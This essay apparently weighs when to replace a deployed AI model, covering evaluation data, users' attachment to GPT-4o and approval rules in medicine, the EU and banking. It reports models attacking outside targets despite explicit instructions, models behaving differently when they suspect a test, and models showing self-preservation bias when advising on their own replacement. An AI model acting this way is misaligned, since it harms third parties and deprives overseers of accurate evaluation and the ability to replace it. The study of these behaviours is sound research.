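| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |

The rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models. It also rose sharply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in Anthropic's later models. Given this pattern, an assessor could hardly be 96% sure in advance that the next model's rate will be no higher. A company that stayed with Opus 4.8 when Mythos 5 appeared would have avoided a much more dangerous model, at least for this kind of work, but one that kept Mythos 5 when its successors appeared would have been using the worst of the eight.

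Lack of skill seems to explain part of the older models' lower rates. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, the main explanation in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. For the later Claude models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, it was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Järviniemi and colleagues expect that models held back by practical obstacles could attack more often where attacking is easier. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model reached the limit on how much text it can process at once.

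Lower capability reduces only some kinds of harm. A model that can't plan an attack may still give a customer dangerous advice, and it may do so more often than a better-informed successor. A less capable model also gives less help to someone who wants to misuse it, but it may be easier to talk into helping. Because the model's weights never change, any way people discover to do that keeps working until the provider blocks it in the surrounding software or retires the model.

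Long service also gives people time to find a model's flaws, and a known flaw can be a strong reason to replace it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation, starting from Mythos 5's summary of its work so far. They edited the summary to make clear that the software project's owner was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still continued in 3 of 25. When asked separately about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in these replays.

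A company could cite AISI's results as a reason to upgrade or as a reason to keep its current model, because the newer Claude models also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. If the later models behaved well because they suspected a test, their low rates of bad behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

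Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported in April 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests, and that Mythos Preview appeared to be more aware of them than Opus 4.6. AISI had warned in 2025 that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success, which tests could fail to catch. Test recognition distorts a record from real use less than it distorts a test score, so a long record becomes more valuable relative to a good score as models get better at recognising tests.

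A model that thinks its target is simulated may also behave worse in a test than it ordinarily would, because it expects an attack to harm nobody. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But this belief does not make a model's actions harmless. During the July incident, Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes a simulation.

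The uncertainty about the later models is large but limited. If Opus 5.5 had suspected a test in 90% of its 300 runs and the company ignored all of those, the remaining 30 runs, all clean, would still put its attack rate below about 10% at 95% confidence, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. For that pair, the evidence favours the newer model unless it often suspected a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, or the runs without suspicion happened to be the less tempting ones. Unspoken suspicion is a real possibility, because when the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its behaviour 45% of the time, although it had raised the idea in only 2% of runs.

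Even if these test results are accurate, they can't replace a long clean record. By the rule of three, 300 runs without an attack show only that the rate is below 1%, and because the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios, they are probably weaker evidence than 300 independent ones. All the runs were difficult security exercises with the cyber safeguards off, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other kinds of work. For a company whose model answers customers and can't reach outside systems, a difference between 60% and 0% on this test is a reason not to trust Mythos 5 with more access, but it is much weaker evidence about which model would more often give a customer harmful advice.

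## Users' familiarity with a model and their resistance to its replacement

The calculations so far treat each model as if it worked alone. In many jobs a person reads the model's output and decides whether to use it, so the result also depends on how well that person knows where the model goes wrong. People learn this through use, and what they have learned about the current model may be wrong for its replacement.

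### What users learn about a model's errors

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Because she doesn't know this, she may trust its wrong predictions, and she and the software together may do worse than before.

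Trust here means a user's learned mental model of when the software is right. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, similarly define trust as the probability that a user will accept a prediction in a particular case. A doctor can therefore trust the same tool fully for one patient and hardly at all for the next.

An update is *compatible* with a user's picture if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the tool and the old version was right. A developer with many users can't track what each of them believes, so Bansal and colleagues also define a score that compares only the two versions:

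compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. In the customer-service example, suppose again that the candidate alone succeeds on 3% of requests and the incumbent alone on 1%. Both succeed on 94%, which gives a score of 94/95, or about 99%.

Even this update can do harm at first. Suppose staff review every reply and catch 80% of the incumbent's errors because they know its weak spots. The incumbent makes 50 errors per thousand requests, so 10 reach customers. The candidate makes only 30, but 10 of them are in places where staff have learned not to look. If staff miss those 10 and catch 80% of the other 20, 14 errors reach customers. With these numbers, the switch makes the service worse whenever staff miss those 10 and catch more than two-thirds of the errors they know to look for. Once staff catch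 80% of all the candidate's errors, only six reach customers.

### Experiments on updates

Bansal and colleagues tested this effect in an online game. Paid participants judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead have the game compute the correct answer, with no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its answer would break even on average. The only way to make money was to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

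The game lasted 150 rounds. Halfway through, three groups received a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. In the first group, Marvin made errors on the same kinds of objects as before. In the second, it made errors on only some of them, such as small blue squares. In the third, it made errors on objects it used to get right. The first two updates, which were compatible with what players had learned, raised their scores. The third, incompatible update left players worse off than those who had no update, although their scores steadied again as they learned the new pattern.

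The payoffs explain much of this result. A player who knows exactly when Marvin errs earns an average of 3.2 cents a round with the old version and 3.4 with the new one, so the update is worth at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, less than the 16 cents a player loses by accepting one wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues chose the heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and the same update might have helped from the start if the penalty had been small.

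Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from 76% down to 40%. They then changed the quantity that training minimises to

L + λ·D

where L is the usual penalty for errors, D is the same penalty counted only on examples the old version got right, and λ sets how much compatibility matters. Some compatibility cost almost no accuracy, but high compatibility could cost a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the extra penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by amounts that varied widely from one group of users to another.

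Adam and colleagues instead keep both versions and use the new one's answer only when it is more confident than the old one. If both models' confidence levels are accurate, the combination is at least as accurate as the new model alone and makes no more new errors. These remedies were designed for classifiers. A company that rents a language model can't retrain it, and can run the old version alongside the new one only until the provider retires the old version.

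People sometimes trust updates too much rather than resist them. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In that research, just telling users about an update also helped to repair trust after failures. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), the experimenters told some participants that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and others that their answers were only for quality control. Each session took about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens to trust that people have built up over months.

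*One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a diary study, followed ten people in their twenties who each used several AI models. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining their background to another seemed more trouble than it was likely to be worth. One, a wildlife photographer, said that "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds" and that teaching Claude the same could take a day. Three tended to blame their own instructions when a model's answer disappointed them, a habit that favors whichever model they already use. But one of those three also said that he trusted only benchmarks and switched as soon as a new model scored higher.

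### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's attempt to replace GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users resisting a switch. OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

The model changed during that time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering and agreeable, then withdrew the update. The name "GPT-4o" had therefore covered several versions by the time users asked for the model back.

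On 7 August 2025 GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model and GPT-4o disappeared from most users' menus, without warning according to TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT-5 vs ChatGPT-4o with 5 prompts* (2025). Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that the company would watch usage to decide for how long. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said that the component that picks a model for each request had failed for part of launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Many people therefore first tried GPT-5 while it was faulty.

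GPT-4o's return did not fully restore the old service. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

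Users' resistance delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas, and had preferred the model's warmth. It said that their feedback had shaped the personality and tone controls of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand among people who had the choice, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying customers. It also reflects OpenAI's decision to make a different model the default.

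### What users said they would lose

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest against GPT-4o's replacement. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described a personal attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts.

Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and includes 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini classified the posts using written rules. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. The table shows how many of those posts gave each reason, and a post could count towards two reasons.

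| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

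These shares describe a protest movement, not GPT-4o's users in general. People who preferred GPT-5, or changed models without complaint, had little reason to use the hashtag, and those who used it posted ten times each on average. The classification is also provisional. Wu had one person reclassify 200 posts by reason and compared the results with the majority classification from five AI models. Agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six main reasons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

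Complaints about response quality, or about the lack of an equivalent, are testable. If GPT-5 really was worse at a user's creative work, keeping GPT-4o for that work was not lock-in, which requires a better alternative. The value of a relationship with a model is harder to classify. It isn't evidence for other users about which model is better, but for someone who wants a companion, a familiar manner is part of what the product is for. A shared working history mostly makes switching harder, and this difficulty shrinks as the user gets to know the new model. Appeals to rights concern who should decide, and would apply even if the successor were better in every respect.

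Of the posts that praised GPT-4o's style or responses, 42% also appealed to trust or the relationship, so these motives are hard to separate. A blind comparison removes the effect of the name. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* describes an informal one in which people voted on pairs of unlabelled replies, and the results they posted were split. But the voters were volunteers, and single replies can't show what a model is like to work with for a year.

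Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the common complaint that newer models had lost empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations, about topics such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The three models' average empathy scores were almost the same, between 8.73 and 8.83. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell as low as 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

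This is some evidence that users misjudged what had changed, but it doesn't show that they imagined the difference. Nobody has yet checked the judge's scores against those of human clinicians, and Michael Keeman founded the company that sells the scoring system. The test used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that users complained about. The GPT-4o it tested may not have been the version they missed, since OpenAI, according to Wu, never offered developers a fixed copy of its later versions. Two models can also score the same for empathy and still differ in style.

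Users' liking for a model doesn't prove its quality, since people may enjoy flattery that does them no good, as with the April 2025 update that OpenAI rolled back. But OpenAI changed later models in response to the protest, so it evidently accepted that the complaint was partly about quality.

### The case for continuity

Many protesters asked for more than their old model back. Of the 27,560 posts in Wu's study that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions, 42% for access to GPT-4o, and 12% for a fairer transition, with proper notice and adequate replacements. Lai found that users who posted about the loss of choice often framed it as a matter of rights. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. A provider could meet most of these demands without running an old model forever.

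A period in which both models are available also lets staff try the candidate on some of the work while the incumbent handles the rest, so they can learn its weak spots before they depend on it. In the customer-service example, staff don't yet know those weak spots when the switch happens, so at first four more errors per thousand requests reach customers. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about releases from several providers, recommends keeping established models available during transitions where possible. OpenAI has since moved in this direction, giving 90 days' notice before removing its o3 model from ChatGPT (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*).

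The main argument against a long overlap is that it leaves the people most attached to the old model exposed to its faults for longer. If Keeman and Keeman's scores are right, someone who relied on GPT-4o in a crisis had more to gain from a successor than the average user. The same scores are also a reason for that person to be cautious, because GPT-5-mini scored two points lower than GPT-4o for safe advice in the conversation about panic attacks.

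### Asking the incumbent about its own replacement

An organisation considering an upgrade may ask its current model for advice. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether such advice depends on the role the model is given. They generated 1,000 scenarios, each with benchmark scores for a deployed model and a candidate that was up to five percentage points better on average. They gave each scenario to the same language model twice, telling it once that it was the deployed system and once that it was the candidate.

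The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the deployed system when cast as that system, but recommended the upgrade when cast as the candidate. A model that went only by the scores would have a rate near zero. Of the 23 models tested, 13 had rates above 40%. The rate was 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2, 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the deployed role, models often cited switching costs or operational risks that weren't in the scenario, and in the candidate role they called the same costs negligible.

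The bias was strongest when the candidate led by less than two percentage points, about the size of its lead in the customer-service example. With leads that small, keeping the old system can be sensible. When Migliarini and colleagues asked models to compare the two systems as outside evaluators, the models also often favoured the old one. As the lead grew, models in the evaluator role switched to the candidate, while strongly biased models in the deployed role kept resisting.

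In another test on six models, the scenario described the deployed system as a known security risk that produced malicious or vulnerable code more often than the candidate did. The rates still ranged from 31% to 78%.

These results don't establish that the models have any drive to survive. A model told that it is the deployed system may simply be arguing the side it was assigned. Whatever its cause, the bias matters to an organisation that wants sound advice. Small changes to the instructions had large effects. For one version of Qwen3, the rate fell from 77% to 48% when the instructions put the company's utility first, and to 32% when they told the model to accept replacement. More reasoning before the answer also lowered the rate for gpt-oss-20b, from 70% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest.

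A model that seldom resists replacement may still give bad advice. Migliarini and colleagues also tested models under their real names, with published benchmark results. For nearly every rival, including some with lower scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced in at least half of the trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results. Such advice would keep a customer with the same provider while appearing to favour upgrades.

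An organisation can run the same check on its own decision by giving the model the figures twice, swapping the roles the second time, and ignoring the advice if the answer changes. It can also leave out the names and describe both systems as other companies' products. It needs similar care when the incumbent grades a candidate's replies, because earlier work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models systematically favour their own output when judging. Using a grader from a third provider, checked against human verdicts on a sample of replies, avoids this self-preference.

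## Approval rules that favour models already approved

A company may have good evidence for a new model, and staff who want to use it, but no permission to deploy it. Suppose a regulator has to review every model before companies use it, and approved the company's current model two years ago. The company can keep that model without doing anything, but to switch it has to pay for tests, file an application and wait for months. If it decides that the improvement isn't worth the trouble, the current model stays in service without anyone having compared the two.

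Approval rules can favour the incumbent model in three ways. Some require a fresh review of every significant change. Some exempt systems that were in service before the rule took effect. Some grant approvals without an end date, so the company never has to show that the old model is still good enough.

### How the cost of a review slows replacement

Suppose a company loses g dollars a month for each month that its model lags behind the newest one, so a model five months behind costs it 5g a month. Each review costs R dollars. If the company switches every T months, its model is T/2 months behind on average, and its total cost per month is

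gT/2 + R/T

The average monthly cost of reviews and delayed improvements is lowest when the company switches models every T = √(2R/g) months, where R is the cost of a review and g is the monthly value of each month of progress. With g at $1,000 and a review at $50,000, the company should switch every 10 months. If the review costs $200,000, it should wait 20 months. A service with ten times the traffic gains ten times as much from each month of progress, so it would switch about three times as often. The cost of a review therefore delays better models most at small services.

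As long as models keep improving, the company eventually applies for a review. But if there is only one improvement, worth $1,000 a month, it has to stay in use for 50 months to pay for a $50,000 review, and a company that expects to close the service sooner will never apply. If the review takes five months, each model is also five months old on its first day of service, or two or three versions behind at the recent pace of releases.

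### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker that needs to change a device already on sale generally has to make another submission to the FDA. Feng (2020) writes in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* that software algorithms had to be locked at that time, meaning that they could not change after approval. A locked algorithm can still get worse as patients and clinical practice change.

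The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most reached the market because their makers showed they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. A new version therefore doesn't have to be better than the old one, and the main obstacle is the submission itself. Products built on generative AI, which includes language models, face a higher barrier, and as of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any.

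Since 2022, US law has allowed a maker to have future changes authorised in advance by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The plan sets out which changes the maker intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they may have. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan exactly (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan is not blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A maker probably could not use one to switch to a new language model released the following year.

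Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Some makers of the other 751 devices may not plan any changes, and the rest can still apply in the ordinary way. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that both experienced and inexperienced makers had obtained plans. Dabek and colleagues concluded that something other than inexperience must be holding makers back, but they had not identified it.

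One of the few published examples is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of those without it, compared with 86.6%.

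These figures imply that the versions disagreed on only 10 patients and that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine, so a rule that required proof of improvement would have rejected the update. Version 2 easily passed the test that the plan required instead, a *non-inferiority test*, which checks that a candidate is not worse than a reference by more than a stated margin, here 10 percentage points.

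The maker also kept version 1 for patients whose lung capacity is unknown, so it did not have to abandon the approved model to release the update. But the margin is wide for a tool that detects fewer than half of the cases, and a series of updates that each performed slightly worse, while staying within the margin, could add up to a serious decline. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve.

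### Why regulators want to review changes

The usual argument for fresh review is that approval applies to the version the regulator examined. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains that an algorithm that keeps changing could diverge from that version, and the original evidence of safety might no longer apply. Professional guidance quoted in *AI in imaging* adds that an error in an AI system can harm many patients at once, and that assessors lack the long real-world experience that helps them judge the risks of older technology.

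New AI medical devices do seem to need watching. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which were involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That share probably overstates how much riskier the first year is, because devices authorised shortly before the study ended had no later years in which to be recalled. The FDA had authorised all of these devices, so the recalls are at least as strong a reason to monitor devices closely after release as to review them more beforehand.

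There are also reasons to review new versions outside medicine. A regulator that approved every new version automatically would have approved Claude Mythos 5, which attacked outside targets in tests far more often than the older Claude Opus 4.8. But the need to examine new versions doesn't justify leaving old ones unexamined.

### The EU's exemption for systems already on sale

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the fields in which a stand-alone system can count as high-risk, including employment, education, migration and access to essential services. AI built into certain regulated products can also be high-risk. This section uses a tool that ranks job applicants as its example, because an ordinary customer-service assistant would usually not be high-risk.

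The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than planned, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by its date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A seller that has lawfully placed even one unit on the market by then can keep selling others of the same type and model without further obligations or certification.

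Suppose one company launches its applicant-ranking tool in November 2027 and a competitor launches an equally good one in January 2028. The competitor has to meet all the high-risk requirements, while the earlier company can keep selling its tool to private employers indefinitely without meeting them. If the earlier company improves its tool in 2029 and the improvement counts as a significant change, the tool has to meet all the requirements and go through a *conformity assessment*, the Act's procedure for showing that it does. To avoid this, the company may leave the tool as it is.

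A recital of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An exempt tool has usually never had such an assessment, so its seller has no approved list of planned changes to rely on. The definition also doesn't mention replacing the language model inside a product, which gives a cautious seller another reason to keep the existing model.

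The exemption is most valuable to a company that runs its own copy of a model and never updates it. A company that rents a hosted model has to replace it when the provider retires it, and could then lose the exemption.

Two limits reduce the effect. The Act's bans apply to old systems too. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must also comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed, but there is no such deadline for systems intended for private customers.

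The European Union justified these choices by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that providers needed time and legal certainty. Cuatrecasas reports that the European Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards became available, but the Council and the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates. Sellers can plan more easily around fixed dates, but they also know exactly how long they have to get a product into the exempt group.

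### Model risk guidance for US banks

Banks have used statistical models for lending and risk for decades, and US regulators advise them on how to check these models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance still expects banks to do most of their checking before a model enters service. This validation covers the model's design, its limitations and how well its outputs match real outcomes. In urgent cases, a bank can use a model before validation is complete if it adds safeguards, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This lets a candidate start building a track record while the review is still under way.

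Banks are expected to monitor whether each model in service still performs as intended, and to consider adjusting or rebuilding it if it doesn't. But this monitoring compares the model with its own expected performance, so a model that works as planned passes even if a much better one is available. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the new guidance leaves the frequency to the bank.

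The guidance has little direct force over language models. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) says the agencies plan to request information about generative and agentic AI. Until they go further, a bank's own committees mostly decide how hard it is to replace one language model with another.

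### What happened when governments exempted old cars and power plants

Economists have studied exemptions for old equipment since the early 1980s. They call a rule *vintage-differentiated* if it sets stricter standards for newer equipment. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews the theory and the evidence.

In the basic model, a machine costs more to maintain each year, and its owner retires it when maintenance uses up the net revenue it earns. A strict standard for new machines makes them more expensive. Firms then buy new machines only if revenue per machine rises, and the higher revenue also keeps old machines profitable longer. If newer machines would have been cleaner anyway, a stricter standard can increase total pollution for a time.

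Gruenspecht (1982) applied this reasoning to cars. An owner scraps a broken car if the repair costs more than it would add to the car's value over scrap. Suppose a repair costs $900 and the car is worth $1,000 repaired or $200 as scrap. The repair would add only $800, so the owner scraps the car. If emission standards make new cars more expensive, more people want used ones. Once the repaired car is worth $1,150, the repair adds $950, so the owner makes the repair and the old car stays on the road.

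Gruenspecht measured the effect by estimating how strongly car sales and scrapping respond to prices, then combining the results with a separate estimate of how much the 1981 US standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides added to the cost of a new car. Stavins reports that the standards reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher, while nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions would be 4.5% lower and hydrocarbon emissions 15% lower. The study appeared in 1982, so most of these figures are projections. They suggest that the exemption delayed the benefit by several years but did not cancel it.

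Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, later measured more directly how scrapping responds to used car values, using the way petrol prices change the values of different cars. A 1% rise in a car's value reduced scrapping by about 0.7%. In their model of fuel economy standards, 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings were lost because people kept older cars longer.

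Power plants last longer than cars, so an exemption has more time to do harm. US law required new coal plants to install costly pollution controls but exempted existing ones unless their owners made major modifications. Stavins summarises a study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), who found that environmental regulation increased the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. They mostly did not find that older plants polluted significantly more, but Maloney and Brady (1988), using different data, concluded that delayed retirement had harmed the environment.

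New coal plants had to run scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide but are expensive to operate. Stanton (1993) found that when demand was low, some utilities cut output at these plants and kept older ones running at full capacity. Something similar could happen with AI if a rule requires a person to check every answer from a newly approved model but not from an exempt older one. A company with both would save money by sending more work to the older model.

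Owners could also lose the exemption by improving an old plant, much as a seller can under the AI Act. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that this risk reduced investment in existing coal plants, but found no discernible effect on how they operated.

Ending an exemption doesn't necessarily remove the old equipment. Synapse Energy's *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998) estimated that old US coal plants avoided about $9 billion a year in pollution control costs. Holding them to the same standards as new plants would have cut their sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions by about 75%, mostly by making the old plants cleaner, and few would have closed.

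### How far this evidence applies to software

The economic reasoning applies to AI better than the numbers do. Stavins expects exemptions to do most harm when equipment deteriorates slowly and newer versions are much better. A model's weights don't wear out, so rising repair bills will never force an owner to replace an exempt model. But models become outdated much faster than power plants, and providers retire the models they host.

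The costs also differ. An emission standard makes every new car more expensive, whereas a developer mostly pays for a model's review once and can spread that cost over all its customers. A 22% increase in the age of power plants is therefore very weak evidence of how much longer a widely used language model would stay in service. The comparison is closer for a small company with a specialised product, or where a rule adds a cost to every use.

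The cost of complying is a weaker reason to exempt old AI models from new requirements than to exempt old equipment. Adding pollution controls to an existing plant often costs more than building them into a new one, but testing an old model costs about as much as testing a new one, and a company can use the same test for both. Other requirements may still be harder for an old model to meet, for example if its developer kept poor records of the training data.

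The studies of cars also assume that newer cars are cleaner. Newer AI models aren't always better, so keeping an older one in service is sometimes beneficial. An exemption depends on the launch date, so it protects the older model whether or not it is better.

### Remedies that governments have adopted

Agreed change plans are the only remedy makers of AI products have used in practice that directly addresses the need for fresh review. They work well for changes the maker can describe years ahead, such as training a scan-reading model on more patient data. They are much less useful when the improvement comes from another company's new model, because the maker could not have known its design in advance.

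If approvals expire, the company has to pay for a review at renewal whether it submits the old model or a new one, so avoiding a review is no longer a reason to keep the old model. The old model may still have an advantage if its review costs less because many of its documents and tests already exist.

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 limits certificates from outside assessors to four years for stand-alone high-risk systems and five for AI in regulated products, and requires a new assessment before any extension. The limit affects few stand-alone systems because only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessor. The high-risk requirements have not yet taken effect, so nobody knows how these renewals will work for AI. A company could go through three hosted models as short-lived as Claude Sonnet 4.5 before a four-year certificate expires.

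Shorter approval periods would make it more likely that an approval expires before a successor is ready, in which case the service has to stop or the regulator has to grant an extension. The regulator should also consider the old model's long record on rare serious failures when deciding whether to renew its approval.

The EU's 2030 deadline for systems used by public authorities ends an exemption in the same way. It gives owners several years' notice and requires them to bring old systems up to the new standard, but doesn't force a switch. The estimate for US coal plants suggests that this could bring large benefits even if most old systems stay in service.

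US environmental law has also tried treating old and new equipment alike. In 1990 Congress introduced a trading system for sulphur dioxide that required plants of any age to hold allowances for their emissions. According to Stavins, the system overcame the inefficiencies of the earlier rules for that pollutant. An owner choosing between an old plant and a new one then had to consider the cost of pollution from both.

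### Proposals that still need testing

Regulators could require a periodic review of the incumbent against current alternatives. The bank guidance says that the frequency of monitoring will depend partly on the availability of new modelling approaches, but it doesn't require a comparison with them. In medicine the discussion is still about monitoring. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA asked for public comment in September 2025 on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, and that Congress later ordered it to assess whether it needs new powers for this purpose.

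Such a review could require little testing of ordinary performance. In the customer-service example, about 270 shared tasks are enough to establish the candidate's two-point lead. The company would still need a reason to act on the result, so a regulator could require it either to switch or to explain in writing why it is keeping the weaker model. The regulator would also have to stop the company from comparing its model with a poor alternative.

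A rule that judged both models by the same standard on the same recent evidence would go further. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (Dutta, 2026) tested such a rule on models that predicted short-term cryptocurrency price movements, using 48 weeks of historical data. Each candidate was a retrained copy of the incumbent. Both made predictions for the following week, but the candidate's were not used. The candidate replaced the incumbent if its predictions were better by a very small fixed margin.

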